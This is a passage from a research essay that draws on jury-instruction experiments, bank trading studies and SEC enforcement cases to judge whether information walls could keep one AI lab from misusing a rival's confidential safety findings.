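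*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 such studies, with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence still shifted verdicts in the direction it favoured after jurors were told to disregard it. Steblay and colleagues describe this effect as small but "quite robust". *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* reports the result of an older meta-analysis by Nietzel, McCarthy and Kerr, which covered 150 results on jury instructions. The average correlation between receiving an instruction and what jurors did was 0.07, which accounts for about half of one percent of the variation in behaviour.

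Lawyers draw different conclusions from the finding by Steblay and colleagues. Stetson University's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* (2025) uses it to argue that courts should cut improper police remarks out of interrogation recordings, because telling jurors to ignore them will fail. Sklansky's *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013) quotes the same passage as evidence that instructions work, though imperfectly. In a lab, a wall corresponds to cutting the remarks, and a purpose limit corresponds to telling jurors to ignore them.

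Sklansky also lists 33 separate studies, whose results vary widely. In a 1959 experiment, jurors who were told to disregard a defendant's insurance awarded more damages than they otherwise would have. In a 1973 experiment, an instruction completely removed the effect of a previous conviction.

Sklansky objects that many of the experiments compare jurors who heard the evidence and the instruction with jurors who heard neither. That comparison tests whether an instruction works perfectly, but the useful question for a court is whether it works at all. The objection is weaker for safety intelligence. Lab B wants to know whether Lab A behaves as if the warning had never reached its product plans, so people who never heard the secret are the right comparison.

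Mock jurors comply better with an instruction to disregard evidence when they deliberate as a group, partly because they remind one another to leave it out. That would be harder in a lab, because Mei's product colleagues have not read B's file and cannot notice when she relies on it. In another experiment that Sklansky describes, deliberating jurors changed their verdicts in response to the instruction without changing their private beliefs about the case. Unlike a verdict, Mei's sense of which project is promising is private, and it can affect her work for months.

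#### Unable or unwilling?

Jurors' willingness to ignore evidence also depends on the reason the judge gives. Kassin and Sommers invented a murder trial in which the only strong evidence was a confession in an intercepted phone call. When the judge called the recording unreliable, many jurors set it aside. When the judge said the police had no warrant, more of them voted to convict, presumably because an illegal recording can still be true. A rival's test result is like the illegal recording, because the recipient has good reason to believe it.

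More recent work suggests that the type of evidence matters too. *Who is afraid of the pink elephant?* (Engel, Golder and Rahal, 2026) reports online experiments with 1,432 Americans. A wiretapped confession strongly affected participants' judgements, but the researchers detected no bias from previous convictions. Four techniques for helping people ignore the evidence reduced the bias but did not remove it.

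Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019), in *Intentionally Biased*, argue that people in such experiments often use forbidden information on purpose. In one study, they asked participants whether they would use the correct answer to a quiz question when predicting someone else's response, then gave the answer to some of them at random. Knowing the answer biased the predictions only of those who had wanted to use it. In another study, they repeated the phone-call trial with 571 participants. Guilty votes fell when the judge explained what would happen if courts allowed searches without warrants.

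If they are right, a purpose limit is more likely to work than the saying "you can't unring a bell" suggests. A lab could explain to its researchers that exploiting rivals' warnings will make rivals stop sending them. But a product team has a stronger motive than a mock juror to use an accurate fact, and use described as unintended may sometimes be deliberate.

Labs would probably also ask readers to sign a promise. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) tested a signed promise with 322 mock jurors, along with three other techniques: giving a substantive reason for the ruling, casting suspicion on the lawyer who raised the evidence, and asking for advice to help future jurors. Only the combination of all four had a significant effect. In a second experiment with 624 people, the odds of a conviction were 1.47 times higher with the judge's instruction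 alone than with the instruction and all four techniques, a result that only just reached significance on a one-sided test. The forbidden evidence had not measurably raised convictions, so the experiment is weak support for the combination. It is also a limited guide to signed promises in a company, where people could lose their jobs for breaking them.

#### Guessing what one would have thought

To keep B's result out of a decision, Mei has to work out what she would have decided without it. In a similar task in 1989, Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber told students the actual earnings of several companies and asked for judgements that depended on what uninformed people would have forecast. The students' answers leaned towards the figures they had seen, a bias known as the curse of knowledge. Trading in an experimental market cut the bias by about half. Dietvorst and Simonsohn later found that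 most people think the actual earnings would make their answers more accurate in this task, so some of the students may never have tried to ignore them.

Unconscious plagiarism is harder to explain as a choice. Also in 1989, the psychologists Alan Brown and Dana Murphy had people take turns naming members of a category, such as musical instruments. Each person then tried to recall their own answers and to think of new ones. They were told not to repeat other people's answers, but roughly 3% to 9% of their responses did. The participants gained nothing by copying, so they were most likely honestly confused. But a list of instruments is much simpler than a research plan, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how often information would leak in a lab.

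### From mock jurors to professionals

Training might help professionals do better. *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011), a blog post, discusses an experiment in which about 265 sitting American judges ruled on invented cases at training conferences. The results depended heavily on the kind of information.

In a case about a lost arm, judges who had heard no settlement figure awarded $808,000 on average. Judges who had heard that the plaintiff demanded $10 million in failed settlement talks awarded $2.21 million on average, even though the materials reminded them that the talks were not admissible evidence. In a contract dispute, 25 of the 45 judges who decided the case without hearing a recording of the plaintiff talking to a lawyer found for the plaintiff. Other judges first heard the recording, in which the plaintiff admitted that the disputed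 term was never agreed. Of the 24 who ruled that it was confidential and so could not be used, only 7 found for the plaintiff.

But the judges did well at ignoring an illegally obtained confession. Of those who never learned of it, 17.7% convicted, compared with 20.7% of those who learned of it and excluded it themselves, a difference that could easily be chance. Judges regularly exclude confessions, so practice at ignoring a particular kind of information may help, and AI researchers have had little practice at ignoring a rival's test results.

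These experiments make it hard to believe that professional training alone solves the problem, but they cannot show how large the problem would be in a lab. A judge or juror in an experiment reads a short invented case and answers within the hour, with nothing at stake. Mei would have months to forget where an idea came from, but she would also have a lot of other evidence that might outweigh one rival's result. She would face penalties for misusing the information and would be rewarded if her project succeeded.

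The experiments also have a comparison group of otherwise similar people who never heard the secret, which a lab normally lacks. Mei could provide a rough substitute by writing down her research priorities before she opens B's file. A reviewer could then compare her later priorities with that list. A shift towards B's result would not prove that the file influenced her, since public news might also have caused it.

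## Do trading records show that bank walls hold?

Regulators keep detailed records of trades, so researchers can compare a bank's traders with traders at other banks. AI labs have no such comparison group. Suppose a loan officer learns in March that a borrower will cut its profit forecast in April. If the wall holds, the bank's own traders know no more about the company than traders elsewhere, so they should sell its shares before the announcement about as often as other banks' traders do. If they sell more often, and the same is true for many other borrowers, information is probably crossing the wall, even if nobody has found an email or overheard a conversation that passed it on.

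A single well-timed trade is almost no evidence of a leak, since a trader who decides by coin flip whether to buy or sell will sell before half of all bad news. Suppose uninformed traders time their trades correctly 26% of the time and a leak raises this to 32%, roughly what researchers found in Germany. An investigator would need about 400 independent trades for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, 26 of every 32 well-timed trades would have been well timed without the leak, so the investigator could be confident that the bank leaks but unable to show that any particular trade was improper.

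Trading records also miss any leak that nobody trades on. If a loan officer tells a trader a secret and the trader doesn't trade on it, the wall has failed, but the records won't show it.

Two large studies applied this logic to confidential regulatory data and reached opposite conclusions.

### German banks and their borrowers' shares

*Know Your Customer* (Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, 2023, revised July 2026) covers 47 banks in Germany from 2012 to 2017. Germany still allows banks to trade shares for their own profit (proprietary trading). A bank may even trade the shares of a company it lends to, provided that a wall keeps the loan officers' confidential information from the traders.

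The researchers combined two sets of records that supervisors had never linked. The central bank's credit register showed how much each bank had lent to each company, and the financial regulator, BaFin, had a record of each bank's trades. Together they covered about 168 million trades, worth €3.5 trillion, in the shares of 618 companies, along with 39,994 corporate events such as earnings reports, forecasts and takeovers.

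Haselmann and colleagues call a bank a company's relationship bank if it is the company's largest lender or provides at least a quarter of its loans. Such a bank learns a lot of confidential information about the company. German law requires the bank to collect financial information before it lends, loan contracts commonly make the borrower report important changes, and a company planning a takeover may ask the bank to finance it.

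For each bank and event, the researchers took the shares that the bank bought in the previous two weeks, subtracted those it sold, and divided by the company's total number of shares. They then estimated this equation:

net purchases = β₁ × *lender* + β₂ × *lender* × *good news* + event effect + bank-and-industry effect + error

*Lender* is 1 for a relationship bank and 0 otherwise. *Good news* is 1 if the shares beat the market around the event. The event effect absorbs anything that made all banks buy or sell before that event, and the bank-and-industry effect absorbs a bank's usual trading in an industry, such as regularly buying carmakers' shares. A relationship bank might buy more of its borrowers' shares in general, and β₁ would capture this. But if the wall holds, β₂ should be close to zero, because the traders can't tell whether good or bad news is coming.

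Unscheduled announcements give the clearest test, because an expert can prepare for a scheduled earnings report but can hardly predict when a profit warning will come. For unscheduled announcements about earnings or dividends that moved the share price by more than 2% relative to the market, β₁ was −0.10 and β₂ was 0.31. In hundredths of a percent of the company's shares, relationship banks therefore sold 0.10 more than expected before bad news and bought 0.21 (β₁ + β₂) more than expected before good news.

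These amounts are tiny. For a company of average size in the sample, worth €2.2 billion, the extra purchase is about €47,000, although this average includes many cases in which the bank did not trade. The researchers found no effect when the price moved by less than 2%. Skilled forecasting would probably produce the opposite pattern, because news that experts can foresee tends to move prices less.

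A simpler measure counts well-timed round trips, in which a bank buys in the two weeks before good news and sells in the two weeks after, or does the reverse around bad news. A bank that chose at random between buying and selling in each period would do this 25% of the time. The rate was 25.8% for banks without a lending relationship and 6.2 percentage points higher, or about 32%, for banks with one.

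To measure profits, the researchers revalued each bank's holdings at market prices every day. A relationship bank earned about €400,000 more per quarter from a borrower's shares than from those of a company to which it was not a main lender. Banks had 11 such borrowers on average, which brings the extra profit to €4.4 million a quarter. The estimate doubles to €800,000 per borrower when the researchers compare a bank's profits on the same company's shares during and outside the lending relationship, but this figure is not statistically significant at the 10% level. On average, the banks lost money on shares of companies with which they had no such relationship.

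### Skill or leakage?

There is an innocent explanation for much of this. Banks may lend to companies they understand, and their traders may understand those companies too.

If so, the traders' advantage should outlast the loan, because people would still understand how the company works after it repays the bank. But for the same bank and company, β₂ was 0.27 while the bank was a main lender and 0.03 afterwards, which is indistinguishable from zero. The advantage was also more than three times as large in the quarter after a big new loan as in other quarters of the relationship. Companies have to give their bank detailed information before it grants such a loan.

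A sceptic could reply that legitimate research may also start and stop with the loan. A bank might assign more analysts to a company while it is a client and move them elsewhere afterwards.

Events that involve two companies help to answer this objection. Suppose a bank lends to a company that plans to take over another company, which the bank doesn't lend to. The loan officers may know about the takeover because the bank is arranging the finance, but the traders have no special reason to understand the target. Around joint events like this, banks that lent to one company were about 20 percentage points more likely to time their trades in the other company's shares correctly. The same banks had no advantage around that other company's separate events.

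The 20-point figure comes from only 742 observations, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 35 points. Still, this is the hardest of the German results to explain without a leak, because the traders' apparent skill is limited to events their colleagues could have known about.

### Signs of concealment

Haselmann and colleagues also looked for signs that traders knew they were doing something wrong. The advantage disappeared for unscheduled announcements that moved the share price by more than 10%. Nearly all the insider-trading prosecutions that BaFin described in its annual reports for those years involved moves of that size, so traders may have avoided trading on the news most likely to attract an investigation. But the same pattern would appear if compliance staff had recognised the most price-sensitive information and banned trading in the affected shares, which would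 mean the banks' safeguards worked only for the biggest news.

Relationship banks also tended to build their well-timed positions through many small trades. For the same bank and company, this pattern appeared when the lending relationship began and stopped when it ended. Supervisors are less likely to notice small trades, but such trades also move the price less, which any trader with valuable information would want. The pattern is therefore better evidence that the traders were informed than that they were guilty.

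Other traders also seem to have doubted that the walls held. In an over-the-counter trade, the two sides deal directly and know each other's identity, whereas trading on an exchange is anonymous. When a relationship bank traded a borrower's shares over the counter, it got a worse price than on an exchange, by about 22% of the gap between the usual buying and selling prices. The other side could not see inside the bank, so it apparently assumed that the lender knew something and charged more to protect itself.

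### How could risk managers leak a secret?

A bank's risk managers sit above the wall because the international Basel III rules and their German version require the bank to manage risk across the whole institution. This is meant to keep a loan to a company and a bet on its shares from adding up to an unnoticed danger. The lending side's estimate of how likely a borrower is to default therefore helps determine how much the traders may risk.

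Suppose a bank's trader has a short position in a borrower's shares, so the bank will profit if the price falls. The bank's lending side then learns that another company is about to buy the borrower at a high price. A risk manager who knows both facts can foresee a loss. If the manager lowers the trader's limit, the trader has to buy shares to close the position. The manager has not mentioned the takeover, but the bank has bought shares just before good news, and the trader may guess why the limit was lowered.

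Haselmann and colleagues had no records of these limits. Instead, they checked what each bank held 15 days before a major unscheduled announcement. These are the extra purchases by relationship banks, in hundredths of a percent of the company's shares:

| Bank's position 15 days before | Before good news | Before bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Short (gains if the price falls) | 0.81 | No clear effect |
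| Long (owns the shares) | 0.16 | −0.25 |
| None | 0.04 | No clear effect |

The banks traded most when they had a losing position to close. This pattern cannot establish how the information spread, because it could result either from risk managers intervening or from a trader hearing the news informally and closing losing positions first.

Risk management is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Banks that already owned a borrower's shares bought more of them before good news, which lowering a risk limit would not cause. Some information probably passed directly between lending staff and traders. *Turning a blind eye* (Peluso, 2020), an anthropological study of large investment banks in New York, describes people getting around walls through unspoken exchanges, some of which are not illegal in themselves. It helps to explain how leaks can happen, but cannot show how often they do.

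### Shekel trades between 2019 and 2024

Lee and colleagues found a wall that appeared to hold. They studied about 20 million currency trades involving the Israeli shekel between January 2019 and March 2024. Many of the traders belonged to large banking groups that own both a dealer, which trades currencies with clients, and several investment funds. These groups have walls between the dealer and the funds but not between the funds themselves, so the researchers could compare trading with and without a wall inside the same kind of group.

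The walls stopped dealers from doing business with funds in their own group. Dealers traded a total of $5.51 with these sister funds in more than five years, compared with about $2.8 billion a day with outside funds.

To test whether information still crossed the wall, Lee and colleagues looked at days when a firm made a trade that ranked among its largest 0.1%. A firm usually trades more when it knows something valuable, so on those days it would have had the most to tell its sister firms. They then measured whether a sister firm traded more than unrelated firms did. For example, if a sister fund's volume rises from $4 million to $6 million while unrelated funds' volumes rise by $1 million because of public news, the unexplained increase is $1 million. The researchers expressed these increases in standard deviations of each firm's daily volume so that they could compare large and small firms.

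Sister firms might also trade at about the same time because they share a source, such as a subscription to the same research. In that case the sister firm would sometimes trade first, but Lee and colleagues found no such pattern in the five days before each large trade.

They also needed to show that their method could detect a leak if there was one. Earlier research had found that dealers and their regular clients share information, so the researchers ran the same test on those pairs. They left out any client that traded with the dealer on the day of the large trade or in the following five days, because otherwise the dealer's own trade could have raised the client's volume. The December 2024 version of the paper gives these results for the day of the large trade:

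| Who might tell whom | Is there a wall? | Increase in the second firm's trading (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Dealer to sister fund | Yes | None detected; above 0.53 ruled out |
| Fund to sister dealer | Yes | None detected; above 0.082 ruled out |
| Dealer to client fund | No, separate companies | 0.76 |
| Client fund to dealer | No, separate companies | Between 0.18 and 0.19 |
| Fund to sister fund | No | 1.80 |

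The limits of 0.53 and 0.082 hold with 95% confidence. The figure for sister funds covers only pairs that had no dealer in common, since a shared dealer might have tipped off both. For pairs with a shared dealer, the figure was 3.15. When Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis around medium-sized and very small trades, they found no response in any group.

The sister funds' response of 1.80 is the most important result for judging the wall. It was more than twice the response of dealers' client funds, so firms with the same owner do seem to share information when nothing stops them. This makes it less likely that dealers and funds in the same group just have nothing useful to tell each other.

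Lee and colleagues also looked for leaks among hedge funds, among firms of different sizes, and in trades at the start of the Covid pandemic and of the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. Their tables do contain an apparent leak between dealers and sister funds that both trade a lot of currency swaps. With so many subgroup results, a few could look significant by chance, but this one is harder to dismiss because it appears in both directions.

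### Earlier studies

Most earlier studies reached conclusions similar to the German one. According to the review by Haselmann and colleagues, Massa and Rehman found in 2008 that mutual funds traded profitably in companies that borrowed from a bank in the same group. In 2011, Ivashina and Sun found that institutional investors who had joined in lending to a company earned unusually high returns around major changes to the loan. Lee and colleagues also count Chen and Martin's 2011 study of analysts' forecasts as evidence that walls leaked.

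Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu disagreed in 2012. They examined individual trades made through investment banks that were advising companies on deals. They found little sign that the banks' clients or market-makers (who stand ready to buy and sell so that others can trade) had traded on inside information before takeovers or earnings announcements. They argued that detailed trading data cast doubt on studies that relied on quarterly lists of what investors owned. If a fund owns more of a company in March than in December, such lists can't show whether the fund bought the shares the day before a takeover or two months earlier.

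That criticism doesn't apply to Haselmann and colleagues, who had the date and time of every trade, so something else must explain why their findings conflict with the shekel study's.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

#### Could the shekel study have missed a leak?

The shekel study is better at ruling out routine sharing than occasional leaks. Suppose a tip from a dealer would increase a sister fund's trading by 1.80, as much as a tip from another fund does. If dealers tipped off their sister funds after 29% of their largest trades, the average increase would be about 0.52, and the study can only rule out increases above 0.53. The comparison with client funds is also less informative when trading is averaged over the day of the large trade and the days after it. The study can then rule out an increase above 0.41 for sister funds, but even client funds, which do receive information,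 increased their trading by only 0.15.

These limits are loose partly because most funds rarely trade in shekels. The median fund made only 18 trades in the whole period, so there were relatively few cases where a dealer's information could have had a visible effect. The estimates for crises are even less precise. On the published figures, sister funds' response could have been more than 1.5 standard deviations larger in a crisis than in normal times. The evidence on information flowing from funds to dealers is much more precise. Lee and colleagues can rule out a response even half as large as the one between dealers and their clients.

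The choice of measure may matter more than the number of trades. Lee and colleagues measured how much a firm traded, regardless of whether it bought or sold. If a tip makes a fund sell $4 million instead of buying $4 million, its trading volume doesn't change. Haselmann and colleagues measured the direction of trades, and much of their evidence is that banks bought or sold at the right time. A leak as small as the German one could easily have gone unnoticed in the shekel data.

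The German result is unlikely to be due to chance. The same pattern appeared before unscheduled announcements, before takeovers and around joint events, and the researchers found similar results when they left out any one bank.

#### Did the rules get stricter?

Lee and colleagues suggest that the findings might differ because the studies cover different periods. The German data end in 2017, when US regulators were still implementing the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The earlier studies that found leaks used data from no later than 2013. US regulators, who police most of the walls in the shekel study, began their run of cases against weak walls only in 2018.

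This is plausible, but two studies suggest that stricter rules did not stop every leak immediately. From July 2016, German banks with very large trading businesses had to move their proprietary trading into a separate subsidiary, though they still had to manage risk centrally. Haselmann and colleagues found similar signs of informed trading before and after the reform. Kondor and Pintér, also using post-crisis data, reported in 2022 that funds earned more when dealers in the same group did more of their business with well-connected clients.

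The studies also cover different periods and different regulators, so their effects are hard to separate. The banks overlap, though, since Deutsche Bank was in the shekel data and, as Germany's largest bank, was almost certainly in the German data too. The most useful test would be to repeat the German analysis for 2019 to 2024. If the traders' advantage had disappeared, stricter enforcement would be a much better explanation.

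#### What was the secret, and who could use it?

Lee and colleagues expect a private advantage in the currency market to last no more than a few trading days, so a leak there is valuable only if it happens almost immediately. A company's secrets can stay valuable for weeks. The relationship banks in Germany began building positions as much as four weeks before an announcement, which leaves plenty of time for someone to leak information in conversation. Safety intelligence is closer to company secrets in this respect, because a rival's unpublished test result may stay useful for months.

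The studies also covered different kinds of trading. In Germany, Haselmann and colleagues found the leak in trades banks made for their own profit, but no clear effect in trades for clients or trades the banks classified as market-making. Griffin and colleagues looked at exactly those last two kinds, so their result is more consistent with the German one than it first seems. The funds in the shekel study mainly invest other people's money, and the dealers mainly serve clients.

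This can't be the full answer, because the funds in the shekel data did use information from their sister funds when they could get it. But it does suggest that a wall is harder to maintain when the people on the other side can turn a secret directly into profit for their own firm, as a lab's product team could.

#### Who had to know both sides?

Central risk management may be the most important difference. A bank that lends to a company and trades its shares can lose its own money on both, so someone has to add up the exposures. A fund's gains and losses belong mostly to its investors, so the banking group has less reason to let one person use a dealer's secrets when setting limits for a sister fund. If so, fewer people above the wall in the shekel study needed to act on what they knew. This is a hypothesis, since neither study measured it directly, but it would explain why one wall leaked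 and another appeared to hold at similar banks.

It would also limit what stricter rules can achieve. Lee and colleagues describe a typical American arrangement in which the bank records every secret that reaches an executive above the wall, and the executive withdraws from any business connected with it. That works when someone else can decide instead. A risk manager who withdrew whenever a borrower's secret became important would leave the bank exposed to the losses that central oversight is supposed to prevent. A lab executive who must decide whether a rival's warning justifies delaying a release could not withdraw either, unless the lab gave that decision to someone with no say in its commercial plans.

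## What do enforcement cases in finance reveal?

Trading records can suggest that a wall leaks, but they rarely show who passed on a secret or why. A regulator can often learn this by reading a bank's emails, questioning its staff and inspecting its computer systems. Published enforcement cases therefore show how particular walls failed, but they are a poor guide to how often walls fail.

### What the law requires

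In 1988 the US Congress required brokers and dealers to establish, maintain and enforce written policies "reasonably designed" to prevent the misuse of important non-public information (section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act). Firms that manage other people's investments have the same duty (section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act). The policies must suit the firm's business, and in a large firm they usually include an information wall.

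The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces both laws, can penalise a firm for weak policies without showing that anyone misused a secret, and it can call the violation "willful". The SEC's *In the Matter of Goldman, Sachs & Co* (2012), an order that ended a case about research analysts, explains that a firm acts willfully if it knows what it is doing, even if it doesn't know it is breaking a rule. So a finding that a firm willfully violated section 15(g) does not prove that anyone deliberately leaked information.

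In the European Union, a wall is also a legal defence. Article 9 of the Market Abuse Regulation lets a bank trade a company's shares while another department holds inside information about that company. To qualify, the bank must have arrangements that effectively keep the information from whoever decided to trade and from anyone who may have influenced the decision, and it must not have encouraged the trade in some other way. An SEC rule gives American firms a similar defence. As worded, Article 9 might not protect a bank if a risk manager who knows about a takeover lowers a trader's limit, because the manager has influenced the trade.

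A duty like the one in section 15(g) would be more useful for protecting a rival's test results than a ban on misuse alone, because misuse of a research idea would be even harder to prove than insider trading.

### Leaks that were good for business

In the late 1990s, large banks employed analysts to give investors honest opinions about companies' shares, while their investment bankers earned fees from the same companies. The wall between the two groups had to block the bankers' influence as well as confidential information. The SEC's *Federal Court Approves Global Research Analyst Settlement* summarises allegations that this wall failed at ten firms between about mid-1999 and mid-2001. Richard Shelby, who chaired the hearing recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *The Impact of the Global Settlement* (2004), said that managers paid analysts according to the banking business they brought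 in. Analysts published "strong buy" recommendations for shares they called "pigs" and "dogs" in private emails.

The 2003 settlement required the firms to separate their research and banking departments and stop paying analysts for banking work. It also required a chaperone whenever analysts and bankers communicated. Two more firms settled in 2004.

Those special restrictions have now ended. The SEC agreed in December 2025 to drop what remained of them, and *Time to Move On*, by Robert Cook, reports that the court has approved the change. Cook runs FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body on which the AI labs have modeled their planned standards authority. FINRA's Rule 2241, which also covers more than 250 other firms, still requires a wall between research and banking. Bankers may not review draft research or influence analysts' pay, but each firm can decide when their conversations need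 a chaperone.

Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, criticised the decision. Cook replied that the old restrictions had not prevented misconduct. He cited a 2014 case in which analysts at several firms under those restrictions improperly sought business from a company planning to sell shares, and FINRA punished them under its own rules. The case shows that strict separation can fail, but not that it was useless, since nobody knows how many improper conversations the chaperones prevented. Cook also has a stake in whether the old restrictions worked, because FINRA wrote the replacement rule and enforces it.

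Strict walls may also have drawbacks. Lynn's *A Long Time Coming* (2025) quotes SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda, who blamed the settlement for a decline in research on small and medium-sized companies. Cook agreed that coverage had shrunk but attributed this to several causes.

Goldman Sachs later set up meetings at which its analysts could easily have leaked their own unpublished rating changes. The bank's policies prohibited analysts from telling traders or clients about a change in a share's rating before publication. But from 2006 to 2011, analysts met traders in weekly "huddles" to discuss their best short-term trading ideas, and from 2007 they also phoned about 180 favoured clients with ideas from the huddles. Managers told analysts that they would track the ideas' performance, and the resulting trading commissions counted in analysts' evaluations.

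The policies let analysts share "short-term" ideas but didn't define "short-term", and some analysts thought it could cover eleven months. In July 2008, an analyst who had already scheduled a meeting to discuss downgrading a company talked about the company at a huddle. According to the huddle's script, several companies, including this one, would be "under pressure". The next day, the analyst downgraded the company to "sell".

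The SEC found hundreds of rating changes within five business days of a huddle or a related document that mentioned the share. Many could have been coincidences, because Goldman usually held seven huddles a week and each could cover as many as 15 to 20 shares. The SEC did not establish that analysts had revealed the changes in advance. It penalised Goldman for creating an obvious risk and failing to control it.

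Two Morgan Stanley employees leaked secrets about block trades, and the bank profited. In a block trade, a large shareholder sells a big block of shares to a bank, which resells them. If other investors hear about the sale first, they can bet on a fall in the share price, and the seller may get less money. According to the *Non-Prosecution Agreement with Morgan Stanley & Co. LLC* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2024), the bank's staff told some prospective sellers that its information wall made leaks less likely than at other banks.

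But the head of the desk that bought the blocks and a senior colleague were telling hedge funds about upcoming sales. The funds bet against the shares and later bought part of the block to close their bets. This gave Morgan Stanley ready buyers, so it took less risk and could offer sellers a better price than its competitors could.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley & Co. LLC* (2024) describes one such sale. At 1:35 pm on 19 March 2019, a seller emailed the bank to ask for bids and thanked the head of the desk for keeping their discussion confidential. In the same minute, the head of the desk called a hedge fund manager, who bet about $22 million against the shares that afternoon. Morgan Stanley bought 43 million shares from the seller and made a profit of about $3.4 million. The SEC found 28 transactions of this kind, with total profits of $138 million.

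The colleagues who praised the bank's confidentiality to sellers did not know about the leaks. A lab that receives a rival's safety information could likewise assure the rival in good faith that its wall works, and be wrong.

### Senior people on both sides

MIO Partners, an affiliate of the consulting firm McKinsey, invests money for McKinsey's current and former partners and employees. The SEC (2021) found that MIO had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in companies that McKinsey was advising. Some McKinsey partners oversaw these investments while their consulting work gave them access to clients' secrets. According to Consulting.us' *McKinsey investment fund pays $18 million to SEC for compliance failures*, the partners routinely knew about planned bankruptcies, mergers and future products.

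Restricting access to files cannot separate two jobs done by the same person. The SEC faulted MIO for having policies that were inadequate to prevent misuse of confidential information. McKinsey responded that the SEC's order had identified no misuse, but section 204A doesn't require misuse for a violation.

The problem at MIO had a fairly simple solution, which was to have an outside firm manage employees' retirement funds, as most large companies do. An AI lab could likewise bar safety researchers who read rivals' warnings from planning products. People who need information from both sides, such as a bank's risk managers or the executives who set a lab's release dates, are harder to replace.

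### An open database

Virtu, an American trading firm, executed orders for large investors and also traded for its own profit. Its traders could have used knowledge of a customer's orders to trade ahead of that customer's later ones. Virtu assured its customers that an information barrier separated the two businesses.

The SEC alleged that this was false from January 2018 to April 2019. According to a report published by the radio station KELO-FM, employees could see customers' names and trades with a generic username and password that many of them shared. The SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025) adds that the information was in both a main database and a backup.

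The SEC also alleged that Virtu failed to track who looked at the information, Investment Executive reported. If so, there were no access records to help the SEC prove misuse or help Virtu clear its traders. An AI lab with a shared folder and no access log would have the same problem if a rival accused it of copying an idea.

This kind of failure is easy to prevent. Individual passwords and a log would have solved much of the problem without changing anyone's job or pay. But they would not have stopped the leaks at Morgan Stanley, where the two employees needed the information for their work.

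### Policies that nobody tested

Goldman had a computer system that looked for suspicious trading before rating changes, but it issued an alert only if the trading was extremely profitable. For example, one of the bank's own accounts had to make at least $650,000, and a very active client's account at least $3 million. A leak like the one in the German trading study, worth about €400,000 a quarter for each borrower, would probably not have triggered an alert.

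The system still produced 740 alerts between November 2008 and May 2011. Staff closed all but one after a limited review. They didn't know which shares analysts had discussed at huddles, so they couldn't check whether the alerts were linked to those discussions. A plainer warning had come in 2007, when a junior Goldman analyst wrote in a colleague's evaluation that some clients knew about rating changes in advance. There is no record that anyone followed it up.

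Morgan Stanley's own staff created a gap in the wall between the desk that bought blocks of shares and the bank's traders. The desk often asked those traders how to price the shares. If the shares were to be sold in an SEC-registered offering, the desk formally brought the traders over the wall, which barred them from trading those shares. It typically skipped this step for unregistered sales, even though they could involve the same confidential information. The trading division bet against some shares while the desk was negotiating to buy them.

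One such bet triggered an alert in February 2021, but the bank did not review it for almost a year. The reviewer concluded that the traders could not have used inside information, because the bank had bought the block after the market closed. The reviewer overlooked that negotiations were already under way while the traders were building their position. The SEC found that the bank had failed to follow its own procedures and so had not scrutinized the trading enough, but it did not find that the traders had known about the sale.

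Officials may praise a firm's compliance program even when the firm has failed to enforce a particular information barrier. On 12 January 2024, the SEC announced that Morgan Stanley had failed to enforce its information barriers. On the same day, federal prosecutors announced an agreement that reduced the bank's fine partly because it had "an effective compliance and ethics program" when the offences occurred. Both judgements could be reasonable, because the prosecutors were assessing the bank's compliance program, and the two employees who broke the rules had been trained on them. But a lab that shares secrets with a rival needs to know whether the rival enforces the specific barrier around those secrets.

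### Who found out, and what did the firms pay?

| Case | How it came to light | Did the regulator prove misuse? | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research analysts, 2003 | Investigators read analysts' emails | No trial; the firms neither admitted nor denied the allegations | About $1.4 billion in total |
| Goldman Sachs, 2012 | A media report and official investigations in 2009 | No | $22 million |
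| MIO Partners, 2021 | SEC investigation | No | $18 million |
| Morgan Stanley, 2024 | SEC and criminal investigations | Yes, the bank admitted that two employees leaked secrets | About $249 million |
| Virtu, 2025 | Virtu says it told SEC examiners | No | $2.5 million |

Virtu is the only one of these firms known to have reported its own problem. Sidley Austin's *US SEC Files Litigated Charges Against Broker-Dealer and Parent for Misleading Disclosures* (2023) cites Virtu's statement that it volunteered the information during a routine SEC examination. Morgan Stanley cooperated extensively with prosecutors once they were investigating, but it had not reported the leaks to them.

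Industry bodies may also miss such problems. At the 2003 Senate hearing, Paul Sarbanes asked how regulators could have missed failures at ten of the country's top investment firms for so long. He quoted a consumer advocate's complaint that the self-regulatory organisations had done nothing until the investigation pushed them to act. One of those organisations later became part of FINRA, so this history is relevant to labs that want to copy FINRA's model.

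The penalties may also be too small to deter leaks. Shelby calculated that Citigroup's $400 million share of the 2003 settlement was less than 4% of its investment banking revenue from 1999 to 2001, and feared that banks would treat such payments as a cost of doing business. Morgan Stanley had to return $138 million in profits and pay an $83 million penalty, plus interest. Ignoring interest, a bank that expected these terms would gain on average from leaking if it put the chance of detection below about 62%. This calculation leaves out lost clients and the consequences for employees, which might deter people more. The SEC (2024) fined Pawan Passi, the former head of the desk, $250,000 and barred Passi from parts of the industry.

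Some firms have broken the same rule more than once. The Goldman order cites earlier cases against Goldman in 2003, Morgan Stanley in 2006 and Merrill Lynch in 2009 and 2011, all over policies to prevent misuse of information. A second failure shows that a penalty for one weak wall doesn't guarantee that the firm's other walls are sound. It doesn't prove that the first penalty had no effect, because large banks have many walls.

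Virtu's small payment is hard to interpret. The SEC had accused the firm of misleading customers about its wall, but it dropped every claim except the one under section 15(g). The SEC's evidence may have been weak, or its priorities may have changed under the new leadership it had by the time it settled. Virtu neither admitted nor denied the remaining allegation.

### What the number of cases cannot show

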